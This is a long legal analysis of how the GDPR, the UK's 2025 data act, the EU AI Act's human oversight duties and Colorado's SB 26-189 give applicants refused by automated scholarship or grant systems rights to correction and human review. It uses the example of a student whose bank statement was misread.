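Article 16 of the GDPR still entitles people to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected, whether a person or software used the data. A student could use this right to correct a misread income, but not to change a low mark. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that exam answers are personal data but that a candidate cannot use the right of correction to change wrong answers. The GDPR also does not expressly require the programme to reapply its income rule after correcting the student's income figure.

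### The United Kingdom's new rules

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

A British university or funder no longer needs a contract, consent or a specific law before it lets software alone make a significant decision. It must still comply with the rest of data protection law, and Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* notes that the rules remain stricter for decisions involving sensitive data. It must also tell people about significant automated decisions, let them make representations, and give them human intervention and a way to contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes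 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) as calling the change a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

This change disadvantages people who do not challenge a decision, because a deployer no longer has to fit its system into an exception before using it to refuse anyone. For those who do object, the British text is clearer than the EU's in one respect, because its safeguards apply to every significant solely automated decision, including one that a public body takes under a specific law.

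The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, which concerns recruitment, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. The details will depend on the ICO's guidance, which was still a draft in June 2026. The ICO published the draft on 31 March, and the consultation closed on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*.

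CRANE's grant competition took place under the new rules, so researchers whose proposals were rejected by AI without a person reading them may have had a right to demand human review. They would have had to show that losing a bid for up to £50,000 significantly affected them personally, which is uncertain for a pilot project. CRANE agreed to redo the review, so nobody had to test whether they had this right.

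### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. Under the proposed Article 22, a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" if one of the three existing exceptions applies. The article would also let a deployer treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. The rights to human intervention and to contest the decision would stay.

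EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that this would turn a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions. It expected automated decisions to become the default in areas such as employment, credit and access to services, and human intervention to become a formality. In AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), the Austrian Chamber of Labour also objected to the move away from a general ban.

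Supporters see the change mainly as a clarification. People can make almost any decision if they have enough time, so the contract exception would almost never apply if "necessary" meant that no human could do the job. Relaxing the ban could also help some applicants. A deployer that cannot meet an exception may add a hurried employee to the process and then claim that Article 22 does not apply. Its applicants could be worse off than if it had openly automated the decision and owed each of them a review.

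That argument would be more persuasive if deployers reliably provided good reviews. If the programme automated more refusals without hiring more reviewers, EDRi's prediction would probably come true even though the wording of the safeguards had not changed. Much would also depend on how courts interpreted "necessary" once it no longer involved a comparison with human decision-makers. A foundation might argue that automation was necessary because it saved money.

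The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have been more cautious than the Commission. Their first compromise dropped the amendment. A second, which the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explained in April, restored it but left the prohibition and the three exceptions unchanged. It moved the point about necessity to recital 38, in the law's explanatory introduction. The Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again gave people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and repeated the safeguards in full.

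Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so a strict regulator could more easily resist the change. Some people who want reform worry about this kind of outcome. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argued that, without changes to enforcement, the authorities that had read the GDPR broadly would read the package's new exemptions narrowly.

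The Digital Omnibus proposal is not yet law, so the 2018 version of Article 22 still applies. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament had received more than 1,000 amendments to the proposal but had not adopted a position, and negotiations cannot start until it does. On 23 November, Duball reported in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* Commissioner Michael McGrath's assurance that simplification "does not mean lowering standards or weakening protections".

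### The same refusal from an agency and from a foundation

If the student with the misread bank statement lives in an EU country and needs the $5,000 to enrol, the refusal probably affects her significantly enough for Article 22. The regulators' guidelines give university admission as an example of a decision with such an effect.

If a public agency runs the programme and an official approved all 4,000 refusals as a list, the decision was very probably solely automated. The agency could hardly rely on consent, which is rarely freely given when a public authority asks for it, so it would need a law that authorises automated decisions and contains safeguards. Without such a law, the refusal is unlawful, and she can complain to the data protection authority or go to court. If such a law exists, she can use whatever procedure it provides for human review and submit both bank statements.

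In either case, she should also file an ordinary administrative objection, because a data protection request does not normally extend the deadline for objecting. If the official did open her bank statement and added it up wrongly, the objection may be her only remedy, but it should be enough, because the agency would have to look at the same two statements and correct the same $26,000.

If a private foundation runs the programme and nobody checked the refusals, the foundation has to rely on one of two exceptions to the ban on solely automated decisions, contract or consent. If either applies, Article 22(3) gives the applicant a direct right to human intervention, to explain the transfers and to contest the result. If neither applies, the foundation has broken the ban, but a complaint to the regulator may take longer than she can wait for the money.

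Her position is worst if a foundation employee read the statement and made the mistake. Article 22 does not apply in that case, and she cannot file an administrative objection. She can insist that the foundation correct her recorded income to $52,000, but unless its own rules provide for an appeal, she may have to rely on its goodwill to reconsider the refusal.

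## Human oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, but it gives a refused applicant no general right to have a person decide her case again. Much like product safety law, it requires the developer to supply a system that people can supervise and the deployer to assign suitable people to supervise it. If both comply and the software still misreads an applicant's bank statement, the Act does not require anyone to reopen her case. Article 86 may entitle her to an explanation, and the GDPR or national law may give her a right to a review.

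Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the oversight duties also apply when an official makes the final decision. For example, a public university in the EU might buy one system that scores admission applications from 0 to 100 and also reads bank statements to work out which students fall below the income limit for a scholarship. Both uses are high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines.

### What the developer must build in

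Article 14 mainly binds the developer, here the company that sells the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the company must design the system, with a suitable interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the company could reasonably foresee. An easily foreseeable example is a busy official approving a whole list of refusals without opening the files.

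The Act requires human oversight in addition to its other requirements for high-risk systems, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The company therefore cannot sell a statement reader that is often wrong and leave the university's staff to correct its errors.

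The company can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the university to carry out, or do both. A built-in measure might be a screen that shows the bank statement beside the extracted income and highlights every deposit the software counted. The company might also instruct the university to check a sample of refusals every day. The measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's autonomy, so software that sends refusals by itself needs closer oversight than software that prepares files for an official.

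The overseer must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing whether a score of 62 predicts a student's grades or measures how closely she resembles earlier entrants
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
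- intervene in the system or stop it safely, which for this university should mean that unprocessed applications wait for a person and do not become refusals

All five items describe what an overseer must be able to do. Article 14 does not set a minimum number of files to open, and an override button satisfies the wording even if nobody presses it. The power to override comes closest to human review, because an overseer could use it to reverse a mistaken refusal, but Article 14 gives the student no right to request this. The item on automation bias requires only awareness of the tendency to trust a machine too much, which may not stop people from doing so.

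For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, Article 14 usually requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. No such rule applies to education, although the "la Caixa" Foundation chose to have two people check each proposal its models flagged.

### What the university must do

The university must follow the company's instructions and choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. An employee who must ask the head of admissions before reversing a refusal would probably lack that authority. Support should include enough time, but Article 26 does not mention time or set a maximum caseload, and it leaves the university free to organise its own staff.

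The university must also make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It decides which documents applicants upload. If it asks for a statement from only one bank account, neither the software nor a person can easily tell whether a deposit is a wage or a transfer from the parents' savings.

The university must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Six months is short for someone who wants to challenge a decision. A student who is refused in August and learns in March how the software processed her statement may find the university has already deleted the logs.

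The university must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them, even if the system only assists an official. A sentence on the application form would probably be enough. The notice does not have to include the income figure that the software extracted.

If the university counts as a public authority, it must also register its use of the system in an EU database, and it may not use a system that the company has not registered.

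Before first using the system, the university must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. Article 27 imposes this duty on bodies governed by public law and on private organisations that provide public services. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page mentions education as one such service, so a private university would probably need an assessment too. A foundation that gives away its own money has a better argument that it doesn't need one.

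The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists what the assessment must contain. The university must describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long. It must also identify the groups the system is likely to affect and the specific harm they might suffer. Self-employed parents with irregular deposits would be an obvious group to consider. Finally, the university must describe its human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including its "complaint mechanisms".

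These complaint arrangements are the closest thing to an appeal in the oversight rules, but Article 27 sets no deadline for an answer and does not require a reviewer who can change the result. A university could list an email address for complaints and claim to have complied. The National Endowment for the Humanities also gave its grant holders an email address, but the address did not help them. The university must send the results of its assessment to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but does not need the authority's approval.

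### The overseer's ordinary day

Suppose the system processes 300 scholarship applications a day during the busy season and recommends refusing 120 of them because of income. Each refusal takes five minutes to check, so checking all 120 would take ten hours. The university has one overseer, who checks 40 at random in three hours and 20 minutes.

She checks the day's totals first, because a sudden rise in refusals, or in statements the software could not read, may point to a fault. Then she opens the 40 files. To limit automation bias, she adds up the earnings on each statement before she looks at the software's figure. In one file the software has counted transfers from a savings account as income, so she corrects the figure, reverses the recommendation and records the reason.

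If 2% of the refusals are wrong and she recognises every error she sees, the probability that her sample contains at least one is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

After five days and 200 files, it is about 98%. A daily sample is therefore a good way to discover a recurring fault, but it would leave most of the affected students unprotected. The system would wrongly refuse about 12 students that week, and she would open only four of their files. The other eight would receive refusals unless she noticed what the errors had in common and searched for similar cases.

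She could also have a second AI model choose some of the files by flagging refusals where it disagrees with the first. Article 14 does not forbid this. She should still open others at random, in case both models make the same mistake.

She cannot verify an admission score by adding up figures, but she can compare groups, for example by checking whether scores for applicants from vocational schools have fallen since the last software update.

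When she discovers the savings fault, the university has to decide whether it presents a risk to fundamental rights. One misread statement might not, but a fault that denies dozens of eligible students the money to enrol plausibly does. If it does, the university must suspend the system and inform the company and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. Article 26 does not require the university to reopen last month's refusals, even after the fault is repaired, though a conscientious university would do so and an administrative court might order it to.

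### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026 and is separate from the pending proposal to amend the GDPR. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for Annex III systems, which include the university's, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers justified the delay mainly on the grounds that the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

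The Act will apply to systems already on the market on 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly from that date on. According to a recital by the European Parliament and Council, what counts is the date when the first unit of a given type and model was placed on the market. If a company first sells a scoring system in spring 2027, a private university could buy an unchanged copy in 2029, and neither would have the Act's human oversight duties.

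Despite this exemption, developers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gives the same date. The Act does not define "public authority", so a state university may count as one in some countries and not in others.

AI products change often, and replacing the model that reads the bank statements would probably count as a significant change. But the rule gives companies a reason to postpone improvements or describe them as minor. A company could bring its whole system under the Act by redesigning its statement reader to fix the savings fault, but would stay outside the Act if it left the fault alone.

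A weaker duty already applies to all deployers, including research funders whose systems are not high-risk. Article 4 used to require them to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July they have had to take measures to support staff in developing it, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Standards and guidelines

Article 14 does not specify how many errors an effective overseer would catch. Such details could come from harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference to a standard, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

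The Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards organisations missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a new one in August 2025. The first standard appeared only in October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* identifies it as EN 18286:2026, which covers developers' quality management. The others were still in development, so developers had no harmonised standard for human oversight.

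The organisations writing these standards will in effect help decide how closely people must watch the software, and few applicants will ever hear of them. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the standard-setting process more transparent.

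Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already published a guideline on Article 14. It refers to the 2024 version of the Act, but the Omnibus left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. The Commission must also issue guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, and the Omnibus added the deployer's duties in Article 26 to the topics they must cover. The Omnibus set no date for these guidelines, although lawmakers urged the Commission to have its supporting measures ready in time.

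A future standard could judge oversight by documents, such as a manual for the stop button and a training certificate, though a certificate shows only that the overseer attended a course. It could also require a test in which the organisation adds files with known errors to an overseer's work and counts how many she finds. The test would cost more, and one university's result might not hold at another with a heavier caseload.

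### Can the overseer catch the errors?

Critics doubt that people can do what Article 14 expects of them. Green's doubts about human oversight of government algorithms also apply here. A practitioner quoted in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* said that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it may be unclear how a model reached its result.

The Act's defenders can reply that it requires competent, trained overseers and that its rules on accuracy and data should prevent many errors before an overseer sees them. This is a good answer for the bank statements, which a trained person can add up herself, but it is less convincing for the essay scores, because training cannot give her a correct score to compare them with.

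Green proposed instead that institutions be made to justify their oversight. An agency would have to show evidence that its overseers could do the job, and the public could review and reject the plan. Article 27 requires only a small part of this. The university must describe its oversight in advance and tell an authority about it, but it need not prove that the oversight works or seek public approval.

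Another objection to serious oversight is its cost. McClune (2026) argued in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that the overseer needs a real job, and that oversight should cost a little at first and save much more later. The university's figures support this. If a fault caused 12 students to be wrongly refused in a week, less than three and a half hours of checking a day would probably reveal it within that week.

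The developer and the deployer can also each leave responsibility to the other. Suppose the developer's instructions tell the university to check every refusal, which would take ten hours a day, but the university's only overseer has less than half that time. If a student complains, the developer can point to its instructions, and the university can say that it bought a system the developer had declared compliant. For most Annex III uses, the developer makes that declaration without an outside assessor.

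On paper, the Act deals with this problem. The university must follow the company's instructions, so it has to hire more people or stop using the system. The company may assign the university only measures that are appropriate for a deployer to carry out, which arguably rules out an instruction that few universities could follow. Either can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, although each member state decides how far to fine its public bodies. Before fining either, an authority would have to compare the instructions with the university's staffing, and it may not do so until someone complains. Before signing the contract, the university could ask the company for the system's error rates on bank statements like those of the university's applicants, and how much checking time the instructions assume.

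A university that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to score applicants can legally become the developer and take on the duties in Article 14 itself. The chatbot's supplier would normally have to help by providing documentation, technical access and information about known failures, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. In that case, the university would have to build in the oversight measures without the supplier's help.

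### What a complaint can achieve

Anyone with grounds to believe that an organisation has infringed the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that both people and organisations can complain, and that they need no specific interest in the case. A students' union could therefore report the savings fault without finding a refused student willing to come forward. The right has existed since August 2026, but a university that assigns no overseer is not infringing Article 26 until the duties begin in December 2027.

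Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the official text of Article 85, which requires the authority to take complaints into account in its market surveillance but not to rule on the student's refusal. A mistaken refusal is not in itself an infringement. If the university trained its overseer, kept its logs and informed its applicants, the authority might find that everyone had complied, even if the student was among the eight whose files nobody opened.

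A complaint may be more effective when many people have the same problem. Under Article 77, national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority. The authority must request the documents from the developer or deployer if necessary. An equality body that suspected that the essay scores disadvantaged one group could use this power to look for a pattern that no single applicant could see.

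Steptoe describes individual rights under the Act as limited compared with those under laws such as the GDPR. *Recital 170*, on the European Commission's website, states that EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people harmed by AI systems, and that the right to complain is in addition to these. However, the Commission's general page about the law, *AI Act*, describes existing legislation as insufficient for the specific challenges of AI. It mentions that it can be hard to assess whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged in an application for a public benefit.

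The two statements are compatible if applicants can seek a remedy under existing law using evidence made available by the AI Act. A student who objects to a public university's decision could use the logs, if she can obtain them in time, to show which deposits the software counted. An applicant to a private foundation may have no procedure in which to use the logs, and the market surveillance authority cannot award her the scholarship.

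## Colorado's right to meaningful human review

Colorado's new law gives a refused applicant the right to ask a person to reconsider her case, a right the EU AI Act does not provide. It applies even if an employee signed the refusal, as long as software materially influenced the decision. But the organisation must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and universities can use a different procedure that may give her much less.

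### The 2024 Act and its repeal

Colorado's first AI law, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), was broader. It applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful treatment or impact that disadvantages a protected group. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* lists risk management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general among the law's other requirements.

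The 2024 Act also required deployers to offer an appeal against adverse decisions, with human review "if technically feasible". A scholarship programme could hardly have used that condition to avoid a review, since an employee can nearly always read an applicant's bank statement, and the Act did not mention cost as an excuse. But it did not define human review, so an official might have complied by looking at "income $78,000, ineligible" for ten seconds and confirming it.

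The law was due to start in February 2026. After negotiations failed in a 2025 special session of the legislature, Colorado postponed it until June 2026, according to the law firm Seyfarth. A working group began developing a replacement in autumn 2025. That December, President Trump criticised Colorado's law in an executive order and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) attributes the eventual rewrite to sustained political and legal pressure, local and national.

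In April 2026 xAI, the company that develops the Grok models, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, over the 2024 Act. Weiser agreed on 27 April to suspend enforcement, according to the website Tech Jacks Solutions. According to the law firm Proskauer, legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May and passed it by 9 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. Mondaq traces the new framework to the working group, which had started months before xAI sued, though the lawsuit may have hurried legislators.

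The new Act drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments, as Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act* explains. Discrimination by software is still illegal under other Colorado laws, but deployers no longer have a specific duty to look for it in advance. The Act therefore relies much more on refused applicants to notice that something went wrong. Huq, who wanted institutions to repair their systems instead of reviewing individual cases, would presumably have preferred the opposite change.

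### What an applicant can ask for

Suppose a private foundation in Colorado runs the invented $5,000 scholarship programme. Before its software influences any decision, the foundation must give applicants clear and conspicuous notice that it uses such software. A prominent link on the application page is enough.

If the foundation refuses the student with the misread bank statement, it must send her a plain description of the decision and the software's role in it within 30 days. It must also explain her rights and tell her how to request more information about the software and the data it used. She can then ask for a human review and for instructions on how to obtain and correct her personal data.

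The right to correction covers facts. She can ask the foundation to replace $78,000 with $52,000, but an applicant with a low essay score cannot demand a higher one, because the Colorado General Assembly excluded opinions, predictions, scores and "protected evaluations" from correction. The right to human review applies to the whole decision, including scores, so the applicant with the low score can still ask a person to read her essay and reconsider the refusal.

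The Act sets no deadline for requesting a review. For at least three years after each decision, deployers must keep the records needed to show that they complied. The EU AI Act usually requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months.

### The definition of meaningful human review

The foundation chooses the reviewer, who must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. An employee who can only recommend that the scholarship committee change the decision does not qualify. The power to modify is useful when awards vary in size, because a reviewer could increase a partial scholarship without granting the full amount.

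The reviewer must consider "relevant, available primary evidence". For this student, that is the bank statement, not the figure the software extracted from it. In a dispute over an AI-writing detector, like those at Australian Catholic University, it would be the essay and any drafts or notes, not the detector's percentage. The word "available" suggests that the reviewer does not have to look for documents nobody has supplied, so the student should send the savings account statement with her request.

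The Act requires training but does not describe it. It also requires that the reviewer "does not default to the system output". This goes further than the EU AI Act, which calls for awareness of automation bias. Colorado's requirement is hard to enforce in a single case because the applicant receives the same notice that the decision stands whether the reviewer checked a correct refusal carefully or confirmed it without looking.

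Finally, the reviewer needs enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the principal factors behind it. Much of this has to come from the developer, which must give deployers instructions for human review where applicable and tell them about known limitations. A warning that the software sometimes counts transfers between a family's own accounts would let the reviewer find the mistake immediately. But the developer can only warn about faults it knows of, and it does not have to reveal source code or other trade secrets.

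The definition doesn't require the reviewer to be independent, meet a deadline or give reasons. The legislature instead told the attorney general to adopt rules on the details by 1 January 2027.

### The attorney general's rules

The Colorado Department of Law filed its first draft of the rules on 11 August 2026, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The department planned to circulate a revision by 23 September but did not issue one until 6 October. Attorney General Weiser, who heads the department, adopted the rules on 19 November.

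Under the adopted rules, as Staney describes them, a deployer must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and complete the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in it. All three provisions were already in the August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*. The draft would have required deployers to answer questions about the software immediately online, or within ten business days by post or email, but Staney gives the adopted limit as 15 days.

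A review that meets the deadlines can still finish too late to help the student. If the foundation refuses her on 1 August 2027, its notice may arrive on 31 August. If she replies on 5 September, the foundation has until 20 October to finish the review. By then she may have had to pay her fees or give up her place.

The August draft addressed delay by requiring deployers to suspend, or "stay", the adverse outcome during a review "where possible". This would help a student whose university was about to withdraw her scholarship, because the payments would continue. It would help a new applicant much less, since suspending a refusal would not pay her fees. In a competition for ten fellowships, the foundation might at most hold one back until the reviews were over.

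The draft contained other safeguards that the Act lacks. The department revised it twice before adoption, so the final wording may differ, but the draft shows what the state considered necessary. Whenever feasible, the reviewer had to be someone who neither made the original decision nor worked under the person who did. Senior management could not steer or retaliate against the reviewer. Applicants had to be able to explain their objections and attach evidence, and the reviewer's answer had to give reasons specific to that evidence.

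If an applicant had her data corrected, she could require the deployer to decide again using the correct data and send her the result. The student, for example, could get a new eligibility decision after her income figure was corrected. The GDPR does not expressly provide this right.

The deployer also had to record who conducted each review, that person's training and authority, when the review took place, what evidence was available and why the reviewer upheld or changed the decision. Timestamps are particularly useful. If 200 reviews took 20 seconds each, the timestamps would be enough to show that the reviewers had defaulted to the software, without any inquiry into their state of mind. The draft also treated a full reversal as a sign that a review had been meaningful, which was less sensible because a careless reviewer can reverse a decision too, and most confirmations may be correct.

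### What the ban on AI assistance covers

The August draft banned assistance from automated decision-making technology (ADMT), but the Act's definition of ADMT excludes some ordinary tools. A reviewer could add up deposits on a calculator. She could probably use software to translate a bank statement from Spanish, because the definition excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise or translate information for administrative review. She could not ask a language model whether the transfers were earnings and rely on its answer.

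The ban makes it harder for a deployer to meet its duty by having an employee merely approve a second model's opinion, but it also prevents reviewers from using a model that catches mistakes trained staff miss. A more flexible rule could have let the reviewer consult AI after writing down her own finding, so that a disagreement would prompt her to look again.

Deployers can still have a second model check refusals before sending them. The August draft also allowed a deployer to repair faulty software and rerun the decision as part of a review. If 40 students complain about savings transfers, fixing the software and rerunning their decisions could be faster and more consistent than having someone add up 40 statements by hand.

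### When a review is commercially reasonable

The Act does not define "commercially reasonable", an odd test for a charity that gives money away. The August draft listed seven factors for deployers to weigh:

- the type of review
- the magnitude of the harm
- whether the harm is reversible
- the value of examining the primary evidence
- the deployer's size and capacity
- the marginal cost and technical feasibility of the review
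- the availability of qualified reviewers

The deployer had to prove with specific evidence that a review would be unreasonable. Some guidance of this kind seems to have survived, because Staney links to a law blog's article about the adopted rules, and its title refers to a "commercial reasonableness roadmap" for human review.

These factors resemble those the Supreme Court listed in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, and they favour the student with the misread statement. She stands to lose $5,000, the evidence is a document she can send in, and checking it takes a few minutes. The foundation could hardly show that a $150 review was disproportionate. A rejected fellowship applicant who wants three professors to reread her research proposal has a weaker case. Qualified reviewers are scarce, their scores may differ for no good reason, and a small charity may not be able to pay them.

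The draft presumed that a review was commercially reasonable if the applicant faced "a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need". A deployer could rebut this presumption only by showing that the review was technically or financially impossible, or could not change the outcome. Both of the draft's examples of a basic need involved a tenant whose landlord refused to renew a lease.

Losing a scholarship would probably not meet this test. An applicant could point out that the Act lists education as a covered domain, alongside housing and health care. But being in a covered domain is not enough, since the list also includes financial services and the draft does not apply the presumption to a shopper who is refused a store credit card. The loss must also be irreversible, and many students can borrow the money, apply again or start a year later.

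The presumption would be easiest to argue for a student who already lives on a scholarship that covers room and board. If the university withdraws it in midwinter, she may lose her housing as well as her course. A $5,000 award towards tuition is much less like the draft's examples. Fortunately for most applicants, the presumption matters only when a deployer can plausibly argue that a review costs too much.

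In the more worrying store card example, the reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the Act, under which the reviewer considers primary evidence. A foundation could likewise note that $78,000 is more than $60,000 and conclude that the software worked.

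The draft did require the reviewer to consider what the applicant said, including any sign of a transcription error by the software. If the student wrote that the software had counted her parents' transfers, a reviewer who stopped at the comparison would violate the draft. The reviewer might still stop there if the student wrote only that the decision seemed unfair.

### The separate route for schools and universities

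Colorado's universities and school districts are generally subject to the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA), a federal law that lets students see their education records and ask for corrections. Private foundations are usually not subject to it.

SB 26-189 allows a deployer subject to FERPA to meet its duties on correction and human review through its existing procedures for inspecting and amending student records, together with any "district complaint or appeal process". The deployer must offer a reasonable way to request the correction of inaccurate data and "reconsideration where applicable". This is meant to spare schools from running two procedures for the same complaint, but FERPA's procedure was not designed for complaints about decisions.

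FERPA lets a student ask her university to amend a record that is inaccurate or misleading, or that violates her privacy. If the university refuses, she can have a hearing before someone with no direct interest in the outcome, who may be a university official. If she loses, she can add a statement to her file. American courts have held that a student can use this procedure to correct a grade that was recorded wrongly, but not to argue that she deserved a better one. The same distinction could apply to an essay score from an AI model. She could show that the university had entered 45 instead of 54, but not argue that 54 was too low.

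FERPA might not help the student correct the misread income, even though the error is a question of fact. The federal law does not require a university to let a student inspect her parents' financial records or any information in them. If the $78,000 came from her parents' bank statement, a university that offered only its usual record inspection might refuse to show her the figure she needed to dispute. FERPA also does not require a university to make a decision again after amending a record.

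The federal procedure does not cover people who never enrolled, because FERPA's definition of a student excludes anyone who has not attended the institution. Some current students are also affected, since an undergraduate rejected by their own university's medical school has no FERPA rights over that application file.

A university could argue that a FERPA record correction procedure is enough for everyone, including applicants who cannot use it. The Act says that a deployer subject to FERPA need not create a separate process if it has established a "correction or human review and reconsideration process" to comply with FERPA. This provision refers to the deployer's status under FERPA without mentioning whether FERPA protects the applicant.

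The better reading is that the university must give applicants a real way to have decisions reconsidered. The Act gives its rights to any individual when a deployer evaluates her access to an opportunity in Colorado, which plainly includes an unsuccessful applicant. Legislators are unlikely to have given her that right in one subsection and removed it in the next by referring to a procedure that excludes her. The condition about reconsideration would also be pointless if correcting a record were enough. The mention of a "district" process suggests that legislators were thinking mainly of schools, whose pupils have already enrolled.

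The August draft did not resolve the question. It included a model notice for an incoming student who receives only half the tuition scholarship she wanted, and it let the school send the notice through its FERPA channels. So the department counted scholarships as covered and thought a student could be owed a notice before starting classes. But the draft's section on human review did not mention FERPA.

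Until the attorney general or a court settles this, the student may be better protected if a private foundation refuses her than if a university does. The foundation must offer her a review that covers judgements as well as facts. A university could avoid the dispute by offering all its applicants the same review, which FERPA does not prohibit.

### Who can enforce the right

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice, but the Act gives applicants no new right to sue. Applicants keep any rights they have under other laws, so they could still bring a discrimination claim, or a due process claim against a state university that withdrew their scholarship.

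If the attorney general thinks a deployer can still fix a violation, he must notify the deployer and give it 60 days to do so before going to court. He can skip this step if the deployer violated the Act knowingly or repeatedly. The provision expires at the start of 2030.

If the foundation ignores the student's request of 5 September, it breaks the rules when the 45 days run out on 20 October. Even if the attorney general sends a notice the next day, the foundation has until 20 December to offer the review and may avoid any penalty by doing so. The threat of enforcement is likely to work better on a deployer that ignores hundreds of requests than on one that mishandles only her request.

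The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, assuming the department would need less than half of one additional full-time employee. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many actions he has brought and how many deployers he has given time to correct a violation. The Act does not require deployers to report how many reviews they carry out or how many decisions they change, so the attorney general's reports will not show whether the reviews correct anything.

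The attorney general cannot currently enforce the Act. xAI sued over the 2024 law, but Staney reports that the court order in that case suspends enforcement of the new Act until two weeks after the judge rules. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) also describes enforcement as suspended. Deployers' duties still begin on 1 January, but while enforcement is suspended, an applicant whose request for review goes unanswered would have nobody who could make the deployer respond under this Act.

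### Too fast for business, too weak for consumer groups

Business groups objected mainly to the timetable. AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, warned in September that companies might have two months or less to prepare once the state had settled the requirements. It was particularly concerned about human review, because companies would have to find and train qualified reviewers, give them access to primary evidence and document their work. The state ultimately adopted the requirements about six weeks before 1 January. Technology and banking groups repeated the complaint at a public hearing on 26 October and warned of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

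The Department of Law had tried to reassure organisations that Weiser would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adapted. The US Chamber of Commerce replied that such a policy statement was not binding and did not define those words. Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw asked for at least 12 months after publication of the final rules, or a grace period. Failing that, Crenshaw wanted the state to phase in the duties, beginning with those that had the greatest impact, such as human review.

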